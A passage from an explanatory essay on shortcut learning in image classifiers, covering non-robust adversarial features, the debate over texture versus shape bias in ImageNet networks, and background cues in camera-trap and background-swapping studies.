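They also work out a case in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate rule classifies a point $x$ by the sign of $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. For example, suppose one class is centred at 3 on a coarse cue and 0.3 on a fine one, the other is centred at $-3$ and $-0.3$, and the cues vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 0.1. The coarse cue alone would give the right answer about 84% of the time, and the fine cue 99.9%. The best rule is the sign of $x_1/3 + 30x_2$. Starting from the centre of the first class, an attacker can change the answer by moving the coarse cue more than 30 units or the fine cue only about a third of a unit.

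So two pictures can be close together by an ordinary measure of distance and far apart by the measure that best predicts their labels. This resembles the Dreyfus brothers' point about similarity, except that they traced an unfamiliar sense of similarity to the learner, while Ilyas and colleagues trace it to the data. In the latter account, somebody has to add the human preference for robust cues, for example by training the network on pictures altered in the most damaging ways. In their example with bell-shaped distributions, this training mixes the ordinary measure of distance into the one the network learns, and can make the network somewhat less accurate.

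### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether non-robust cues are enough on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong to people. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet.

They first trained an ordinary network on the correctly labelled pictures. For each training picture, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as one that assigns every dog to the class "cat". They then altered the picture slightly until the first network assigned it to the target class, and changed its label to match. A person would see an ordinary dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these altered, relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

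| Training set for the network | CIFAR-10 test pictures | Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network had never seen a dog with the label "dog" except by chance, yet it classified many ordinary dogs correctly. The invisible alterations must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary pictures, and the network learned it.

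The fixed rule gives lower scores but is the more interesting test. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", the network can learn the label from either the visible dog or the faint cat pattern. A network that relied on the visible animal would call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero. A score of 43.7% therefore means that the network often relied on the invisible cue, even though the visible one was also available.

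Other researchers soon repeated the experiment, and the result largely held up in a discussion that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019. Consistent with that result, Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found that networks performed worse when high-frequency information, the finest detail, was filtered out of the pictures, according to *Communications of the ACM*. The dispute since then has mostly been about what the networks learned.

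Part of the accuracy may come from cues that people can see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that when the targets were random, faint robust cues leaked into the altered pictures and could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Leakage is a much weaker explanation when the targets follow a fixed rule, because the strong visible cues then point to the wrong class.

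*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) reports a more serious limit. Nakkiran made alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled their target about 99% of the time, but fooled a freshly trained network less than 2% of the time. When he relabelled these pictures by a fixed rule and trained a new network on them, it scored under 3% on ordinary pictures. The same procedure with the usual kind of alteration gave 23.7% or 33.2%, depending on how he limited the size of the change. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that their account would lead one to expect alterations that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

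Nakkiran's figures also suggest that the network doesn't always rely more on the invisible cue. Under one of his two limits, the network trained on the usual alterations gave the answer suggested by the visible object on 40.4% of the ordinary pictures and the correct answer on 23.7%. Under the other limit, correct answers were more common, at 33.2% compared with 27.3%. So when visible and invisible cues fit the training data equally well, the choice of limit on the alterations can affect which one the network uses.

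Nakkiran objects to the definitions too. Any robust feature can be combined with a term that is zero on every natural picture but changes sharply after a tiny alteration. The result predicts labels just as well as before but isn't robust, so by the 2019 definition every dataset contains non-robust features. The same trick produced any desired fourth number after 2, 4, 6. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition lets such combinations in, and it still needs repair. They defend their experiment by pointing out that a network trained on these combinations would have failed on ordinary pictures.

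### Real pattern or artefact?

A cue that predicts labels in new pictures isn't noise, but Buckner argues that it may still not be a real property of the things in the pictures. It could be an artefact, a reproducible pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. He gives the example of a cycling route in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest used to give him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had no such migraines anywhere else in the country, so the aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it wasn't a property of the forest.

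Artefacts can mislead, but people who understand what causes them can use them. The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train goes by. A naive listener might conclude that the horn has changed, but someone who knows about the Doppler effect can use the drop to work out the train's speed. In the published version of his paper, Buckner adds that whether a pattern counts as an error may depend on what it is used for. When engineers approximate a signal by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots wherever the signal jumps. The overshoot shows where the jump is, which could help someone time a heartbeat, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

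It would be equally hasty to dismiss a cue as an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have a fourth kind of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. Buckner connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's question of why we expect emeralds to stay green rather than be "grue", a made-up word for green before some date and blue after it. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped our sense of similarity to pick out properties that helped our ancestors. Buckner observes that this gives us some reason to trust our own groupings but none to think they are the only good ones, particularly on subjects our ancestors never dealt with. He speculates that networks which predict how proteins fold may rely on patterns outside these groupings.

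One of his proposed tests is triangulation, which means looking for the same cue with several methods and trusting it more if it keeps turning up. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a very similar test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one set of pictures with only the robust cues of a trained network and another with only non-robust cues, then trained networks on each set in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the network learned to match different versions of a picture, fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. They used a simple classifier on top of each network to measure what it had learned, as a fraction of what the same method achieved with natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust cues scored 0.791 with their least favourable method and non-robust cues only 0.307. On a harder collection the figures were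 0.672 and 0.134.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust cues are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is good evidence that many of them are artefacts in Buckner's sense, but it doesn't overturn the 2019 result, because a cue can predict labels in new photographs even if only one method can learn it. They had also taken their non-robust cues from a network trained with labels, so the other methods were given cues that a different method had learned. Another of their results does weaken the 2019 paper. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on pictures restricted to robust cues makes a network harder to fool, which would support repairing the data. Li and colleagues found that much of this protection disappeared under stronger attacks and with the other training methods. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation,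 that a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap. To the extent that this is right, some of the weakness lies in how networks store what they learn.

### What each view predicts

Someone who holds the real-cue view can accept the weak Dreyfus claim that networks can classify things in ways people would not. The relabelled dogs are a more striking example than the tanks, because the dog experiment actually happened. But someone who holds this view denies that such classification must be a defect. Ilyas and colleagues find it unsurprising that classifiers use predictive cues that are fragile only under a "human-selected notion of similarity". On the real-cue view, a network that groups things differently from people may be using real patterns that people miss.

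The 2019 experiment can't establish this by itself, because its test pictures came from the same collections as its training pictures. By its definition, grass is a useful feature for recognizing cows in any collection where the cows stand on grass. The experiment shows that the invisible cues are more than memorized noise, but not that they would still work with a different camera or in a different country or hospital. Researchers would have to test the cues under new conditions to find out, as they would for whatever cue lets networks recognize patients' race from X-rays.

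The three views could each be right about different cues, but they make different predictions about the same experiments. The Dreyfus column below gives the middle claim because all sides can accept the weak one.

| Experiment | Dreyfus view | Data-fault view | Real-cue view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the cue useless in the training data | The network turns to another cue that people would not use | The network stops relying on the cue and copes with new conditions | The network loses accuracy, because the cue carried real information |
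| Keep the training data and change the conditions of the test | Errors follow the network's own groupings | Errors appear where the old link between cue and label no longer holds | The cue still predicts the label |
| Train on examples that fit a human cue and another cue equally well | The network prefers the human cue only if it is built like a brain | No prediction, since the data reward both | No prediction, though either choice may be sound |
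| Train a network unlike a brain on far more varied data | It still generalizes differently from people | It comes to generalize as people do | It becomes more accurate, possibly with cues that people can't see |

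## Do image classifiers prefer texture to shape?

Bubbles and cloudy weather predicted a label only because of how the pictures were taken, but fur goes with cats in almost any collection of photographs. If classifiers sort animals by fur where people use the outline, the way one set of pictures was taken can't be the explanation. Researchers have tried changing the training pictures, the design of the network and the test itself, and their results bear on all three views.

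Until 2018 many researchers assumed that convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, recognized objects by shape. Early layers were supposed to detect edges, later layers to combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers to combine the parts into a car. Some findings didn't fit. Networks did badly on sketches, which have outlines but no surface, and did well on pictures whose parts a program had scrambled. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put shape and texture in direct competition. (Robert Geirhos later led the 2020 paper that defined shortcuts.)

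### A cat with elephant skin

Their test uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The best-known one shows a cat with elephant skin. People see a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

A technique called style transfer produces these images. It relies on a network that has already learned to recognize objects. Let $F_{im}$ be the response of detector $i$ at position $m$ in one layer of that network. The layer's Gram matrix has the entries

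$$G_{ij}=\sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}.$$

Suppose one detector responds with 1, 0 and 2 at three positions, and another with 3, 1 and 0. Their entry in the Gram matrix is $1\times3+0\times1+2\times0=3$, and it stays 3 if the three positions are reordered. The matrix records which detectors respond together but not where, so it is a reasonable stand-in for texture. The program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its Gram matrices resemble those of elephant skin, while keeping the responses at each position close to those for the cat.

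Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, clock, knife and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An animal's texture was a close-up of its skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so a bottle texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. All four networks tested had classified every one of these pictures correctly, so a network couldn't fail to recognize a texture such as elephant skin just because it had never learned it. The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total, and excluded the 80 in which the two categories were the same from the analysis.

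Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. This was one of nine experiments, with 97 observers and 48,560 trials in all. The result is a ratio called shape bias,

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

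where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Texture bias is the remaining share. Answers that match neither drop out.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Psychologists had long found that people, including children, name objects mainly by shape, so the first row was no surprise. Ten other people who were told to ignore the shapes and report the textures still showed a substantial shape bias. Networks that were much deeper, wider or more compact also leaned towards texture, as did one trained on Open Images, a different large collection. In a further control, each image showed an object's silhouette filled with texture on a white background. People again went by shape, but the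 networks' texture bias was weaker.

### Recognition from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that have no information about how the parts of an object fit together. A BagNet computes the evidence for each class separately from every small patch of a picture, then averages it over all the patches. Five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture's area, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet's test pictures. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was about 80.5%, as good as AlexNet.

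ImageNet can therefore be largely solved without configural shape, the arrangement of parts in the whole object, but this doesn't prove that ordinary networks solve it that way. To look for signs that they do, Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures with a method that preserves their Gram matrices. VGG-16's top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard. The method works with a network's own responses, so it may have kept just what VGG-16 responds to. They also covered several patches of a picture, first one at a time and then together. For VGG-16, the effects of covering patches more than 30 pixels apart mostly added up, as they would in a BagNet. Deeper networks combined information over longer distances.

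The patches that counted most for the BagNets often showed something other than texture in the everyday sense, such as an animal's eyes or legs, or a flamingo's beak. A beak is an example of local shape, the form of small parts and contours. The BagNets did use a shortcut for the tench, a large fish that anglers hold up for the camera, and often recognized it by the anglers' fingers.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), a group of psychologists, had drawn the same distinction between local and configural shape in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They filled the silhouettes of objects with the surfaces of others, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. Shape influenced the networks' answers somewhat for man-made objects, but little or not at all for animals. The networks couldn't classify glass figurines or outline drawings at all, but they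 classified some plain black silhouettes correctly. Silhouettes have no inner texture, so the networks must have used shape of some kind.

Baker and colleagues suspected that this was local shape. A follow-up paper, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, describes two ways they altered silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. They scrambled the parts of some silhouettes but kept many of the local edges, and they changed the local contours of others but kept the overall form. They concluded that networks clearly use local contours and seem to have no access to the overall form. The glass figurines and outline drawings are weaker evidence, because networks trained on photographs may do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture. Geirhos and colleagues used cue-conflict images because they had the same worry about their own line drawings.

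### Changing the training

If the training pictures cause texture bias, it should shrink when texture stops predicting the label. Geirhos and colleagues created such a dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its shape but takes on the texture of the painting. Small patches are much less useful for classifying these pictures. A BagNet that uses patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet.

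Training on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, though the network's design was the same and it started from weights produced by ordinary ImageNet training. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". They suggested that networks may be taking a shortcut, because if textures are enough to classify the images, training does little to make a network learn much else.

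The network trained only on repainted pictures was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Its first guess was correct 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the original network. A network trained on both collections scored 74.6%. After further training on ordinary pictures it reached 76.7%, slightly better than the original, but that last stage rewarded the use of texture again. In one set of tests, the network trained only on repainted pictures coped better than the original with every distortion except blur, including noise and low contrast, though it had met none of them in training. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it did not cope better with blur because the paintings are full of fine detail and it had come to rely on sharp edges. On another benchmark, with 15 kinds of corruption, training on both collections lowered the average error score from 76.7 to 69.3, but the network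 trained only on repainted pictures, which had the 81% shape bias, scored 77.3, no better than an ordinary one.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for milder changes than repainting. They first tested whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. The correct label was sometimes the shape and sometimes the texture. One set contained Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large outline of another. The networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letter.

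Hermann and colleagues inferred that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet rather than from the networks' inductive bias. This inference is a little hasty, because a network that learns shape when only shape predicts the label might still rely on texture when both do, which is the case where inductive bias matters.

They then varied augmentation, the altered copies of pictures that developers add during training. The standard method cuts out a random piece of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat may show only fur, so the outline becomes a less reliable cue. When they cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Colour distortion, blur and noise raised it too, and the effects added up. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

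| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Correct first guesses on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| With blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| With noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| With crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| With more frequent distortion | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| With training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

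The training objective mattered much less. Hermann and colleagues tried several objectives that use no class labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Some lowered the texture bias and others raised it. The network's design also had a small effect. The networks still relied on texture most of the time, whatever their objective or design. Their later layers nonetheless contained information about shape that the networks made little use of in their final answers.

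These results support the data-fault view. Changing the training pictures turned a texture-biased ResNet-50 into a shape-biased one, which no change of objective or design did. Hermann and colleagues also conclude that the apparent difference between networks and people may lie mainly in the data they see. But the designer's dilemma still applies, because people chose all of these changes. The weakness on blurred pictures also hints at what the Dreyfus view predicts, that a network that can no longer use one odd cue will rely on another, in this case very sharp edges.

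The middle Dreyfus claim fits the evidence less well. It predicts that a more brain-like design should reduce such differences in general, but Hermann and colleagues found that designs meant to match the human visual system had about as much texture bias as ordinary ones. This is modest evidence against the claim, because these designs copy only a few properties of the brain.

On the real-cue view, a network should lose accuracy when training no longer rewards texture, and accuracy did fall, from 76.1% to 60.2%. But part of that fall must come from testing on ordinary photographs after training on repainted ones. When ResNet-50 was trained and tested on the same kind of picture, which is a fairer comparison, its top-five accuracy was 92.9% on ordinary ImageNet and 79.0% on the repainted version. Texture very probably accounts for some of this difference, because ImageNet contains many breeds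 of dog with much the same shape, and their coats help to tell them apart. It doesn't account for all of it, because repainting also damages outlines.

### What the pictures contain

All of these shape-bias figures depend on the cue-conflict images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the test. The supposed texture also carries colour and local shape, so a "texture" answer may not be a response to texture. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills far more of the picture than the shape does. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

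The first criticism clearly holds for some of the images. A texture made of many small bottles contains bottle outlines, and a network that labels it "bottle" might be responding to the outlines.

An earlier experiment had already shown how much the background matters. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested the same ordinary ResNet-50 on the original cue-conflict images and on altered versions of them. Its shape bias was 21.4% on the original images and 66.3% after they painted the area around the object white. They then shrank the object. Halving an object's width halves its texture per unit of outline, because its area falls to a quarter while its outline falls only to half. At half size, the shape bias was 87.7%.

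The same network can therefore count as strongly texture-biased or strongly shape-biased, depending on how much of each cue the test images contain. No mixture is obviously neutral. Shrinking the objects may unfairly favour shape, since a small patch of fur is hard to recognize. At a quarter of the original size, the network gave the shape or the texture answer for only 42.7% of the images, compared with 65.8% at full size.

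Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial pictures containing two simple items, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, either of which was enough to identify the class. They then paired items from different classes to see which one determined the network's answer. This is closer to the test that Hermann and colleagues left out, because both cues identified the class during training. The networks favoured whichever item covered more pixels, whether it was a colour, a shape or a texture. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest items, the order of preference reversed. Plain symbols on a black background are much simpler than photographs, but the result does not support the idea that networks have a built-in preference for texture.

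The criticism about icons is harder to assess. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but with different pictures, so it doesn't show how much the icons mattered. Regardless of the icons, people had another reason to answer with the shape, because the texture was harder to recognize. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Someone who can't recognize the texture can't choose between it and the shape, so the 95.9% partly measures what people could recognize rather than what they preferred.

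People had recognized almost all the original texture pictures, so style transfer must have lost something that mattered to them. One likely reason is that style transfer relies on a network's definition of texture. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, computed Gram matrices for 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as striped, woven and bumpy. They used a program to group the pictures by their matrices and measured how much a picture's group revealed about its human category. Identifying the category fully would take $\log_2 47$, or about 5.5 bits, and the best of 12 networks reached about 2.7. A transferred texture may keep what a network needs to recognize elephant skin but lose some of what a person needs. The networks that best matched brains and behaviour in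 object recognition were no closer to people on texture, though 12 networks is a small sample.

Kim and colleagues object to the arithmetic as well. Suppose one network recognizes the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%, while another recognizes 80% and 20%. Then

$$\frac{8}{8+2}=\frac{80}{80+20}=0.8,$$

so both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first hardly recognizes anything. A network's shape bias can even rise because it has become worse at texture. Something like this seems to happen when engineers compress a network by storing its numbers less precisely. Stronger compression raised the shape bias on cue-conflict images while overall accuracy fell, and when Kim and colleagues measured the two cues separately, the networks had become worse at both.

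Their last complaint is that the test restricts the permitted answers. ImageNet networks choose among a thousand classes, but the test counts only its own 16 categories. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". Across the convolutional networks they examined, the shape answer was correct for 20% of the images and the texture answer for 30% under the restricted list, but for only 4% and 21% under the full one. The shape bias calculated from these averages would be 40% with the restricted list and 16% with the full one. Restricting the answers is reasonable, because people also had to choose from 16 options, but such a large difference is a good reason not to read much into an exact figure. For example, Geirhos and colleagues measured AlexNet's shape bias at 42.9%, while Hermann and colleagues, who had trained their own copy, measured it at 28.2%.

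### One cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, instead of making cues compete, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They disrupted configural shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces were about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 pictures from 16 categories. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that each kept.

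| | Configural shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

Losing local shape harmed the performance of the basic ResNet-50 by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues deny that such networks are inherently biased towards texture. In a separate analysis of ImageNet's thousand classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included zebras, corn and spiders' webs, whose patterns one would expect to matter. The same ResNet-50 design depended much more on texture after training on aerial and satellite pictures, in which fields and housing look like textures. This again suggests that the data matter more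 than the design.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. The cues are not fully separable, and each treatment only weakens the cue it targets. Shuffling adds artificial edges, and some of the networks had already been trained on similarly altered images. The human participants saw each image only briefly and chose from a short list of categories.

The second of these limits weakens the main comparison more than their paper's title suggests. By their own measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves only about 18% of the shape. With about half the texture still there, the 80% in the table doesn't show how well the network could do without any. The figures make it plausible that local shape matters more to ResNet-50 than texture does, but they can't establish it.

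Shuffling an image's pieces also creates artificial edges, which lower scores on their own. Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of an 8-by-8 shuffle onto pictures without moving the pieces. The seams alone cut the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, and shuffling the pieces cut it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the seams alone and 35% with the pieces shuffled, so most of the drop in its score came from moving the pieces.

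Comparisons between people and networks are safer, because both saw the same altered pictures. The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced the texture, while people lost about a fiftieth. The gap is larger still for local shape, though it shrinks a little under a different scoring rule. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability was above 50%. When they counted the most probable answer instead, the basic ResNet-50's score with local shape disrupted rose from 28% to 36%.

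However, suppressing a cue tests how well a network does without it, not which cue the network follows when two conflict. People kept 97% of their accuracy when the researchers shuffled the nine large pieces, but they can recognize the parts alone and still use their arrangement when it is available. A large drop shows that a network has no other cue that can make up for the missing one. A network could therefore follow texture in most conflicts and still do badly without local shape, so the results of 2018 and 2025 contradict each other less than the two titles do.

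Kim and colleagues took a third approach and showed each cue by itself. Their collection, REFINED-BIAS, has ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. The shape pictures are white contours on black, and the texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognized 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures. A network ranks all thousand ImageNet labels for each picture, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r$ over that cue's pictures, where $r$ is the rank of the correct label. For two pictures whose correct labels rank first and fourth, the sensitivity is $(1+\tfrac14)/2=0.625$.

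Kim and colleagues then divide the sensitivity to texture by the sum of the two sensitivities. For ResNet-50 this gives 0.49, against a texture bias of 0.77 with the older images. The new figure shouldn't be treated as the true value, because it depends on which classes they chose. Ten classes with subtler textures would have produced a lower number. They checked the method partly by seeing whether different kinds of training gave the results they expected, which is somewhat circular. The separate scores also show that, among networks of the same design, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues. That fits poorly with the idea that texture is simply a distraction.

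### Local structure instead of texture

The evidence contradicts the claim that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for texture. The same network prefers shape when the test pictures contain less background texture, and the same design prefers shape after different training. There is much better support for the narrower claim that ImageNet networks of that period relied heavily on local structure, meaning surface patterns and the contours of small parts. This narrower claim accounts for the beaks and fingers that the BagNets used, the silhouettes that Baker and colleagues' networks recognized, and the bottle-shaped "textures" in the cue-conflict images.

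The basic ResNet-50's failure on the 6-by-6 shuffle is consistent with this, because shuffling on that scale would damage almost any classifier that relies on local structure, including one that needs no information about the whole object. Each piece is slightly larger than a BagNet's 33-pixel patch, but the patches overlap, and only about 2% of the possible patch positions fall entirely inside one 37-pixel piece, while the rest cross a seam between pieces.

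The basic ResNet-50 still differs from people under this description. Even with the background painted white, its shape bias was 66%, well below the 96% that people showed with the textured background in place. It also depended far more than people did on undisturbed local detail. The weak Dreyfus claim therefore holds for this network. The middle claim has little support, because modern training raised the same design from 28% to 62% in the local-shape test without making it any more like a brain. One network trained on captioned pictures kept 76%, the same as people.

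## Backgrounds, scanners and hospital markers: does the fault leave with the cue?

Unlike fur, the bushes behind an animal are not part of it. Similarly, a network that classifies an X-ray by the metal letter a technician placed beside the patient has learned nothing about lungs. The obvious explanation is that somebody collected the pictures badly, so if the data-fault view works anywhere, it should work here. If that view is right, a network will drop a cue once it stops helping in the training data, and will cope with new conditions without picking up another shortcut.

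### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a real example of the cow on the beach. A commercial labelling service returned "cow" with 99% confidence for cows in a pasture, but its top five labels for a beach scene with cows included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. We can't estimate how often this happens from a few chosen pictures, so Beery and colleagues measured it with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when something warm or moving passes. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot.

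"Recognition in Terra Incognita" used 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures taken at ten of the sites on even days. They then tested it on odd-day pictures from those sites and on pictures from nine sites it had never seen, in the same region and with the same species.

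The network mislabelled 19.1% of the pictures at familiar sites and 41.0% at new ones. When Beery and colleagues cropped every picture to a box around the animal and trained again, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping nearly halved the gap, from 21.9 percentage points to 11.5, but the error rate at new sites was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones.

The remaining gap doesn't prove that the network was relying on another shortcut. A box around a coyote still contains some ground, and the sites also differ in lighting, type of camera and viewing angle. In one failure, the network misclassified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, which looks like ordinary difficulty with a new view.

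More pictures from the same sites helped very little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures and 83.4% with all of them. Adding sites beyond the second also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten. Finding animals transferred to new sites much better than naming them. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore ran a general animal detector first, then trained a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. This approach is sensible, but it requires new labels for each region. Researchers still use the 2018 collection to study the problem, as *WildIng* (2026) does alongside pictures from the Serengeti.

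### Swapping the background

Camera sites differ in many ways at once, but Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the background in *Noise or Signal* by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, still classified roughly 40% to 50% of ordinary pictures correctly.

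The more important comparison is between two kinds of pasted picture. In one, the new background comes from another picture of the same class, so a bird might stand in front of a tree from another bird picture. In the other, the background comes from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Both kinds have the same rough edges from the cutting, so a difference in accuracy must come from the background. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 after three kinds of training.

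| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Pasted, background of the same class | Pasted, background of a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
| Pasted, background of the same class | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% |
| Pasted, background of a random class | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

With ordinary training, a misleading background lowered the network's accuracy by 20 points. Training on random backgrounds, which carry no information about the label, eliminated this drop. The network trained this way also did little better than guessing when given only a background. The data-fault view predicts this result.

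After the repair, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 86.0% to 73.2%, but probably only about 2 of those 13 points were lost because the background was no longer a cue. The other 11 probably came from training on cut-and-pasted pictures, since the network in the middle row of the table also trained on pasted pictures, with backgrounds that did help, and scored only 75.0%. The drop therefore seems to give little support to the real-cue view that the network lost real information.

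Training on more ordinary data helped much less. About four times as many images reduced the 20-point gap only to 14 points. A ResNet-50 trained on all thousand ImageNet classes had a gap of 6 points, and Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why it was so much smaller. They also found that more accurate networks were better at using backgrounds to classify images, but backgrounds misled them less often. None of these experiments tested for other shortcuts, so the network that ignored backgrounds may still have relied on texture.

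### The husky in the snow

The best-known story about backgrounds is of a network that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. People often retell it as a discovery about a classifier that seemed to work. For example, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) cites it when describing a "high performance system" that calls any canine in the snow a wolf.

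In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a bad classifier that they trained "intentionally", to find out whether people could detect the fault. They chose 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained the classifier, a simple one, on the output of an early layer of an existing network. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier at first, but only 3 did after seeing which parts of a picture had determined its prediction.

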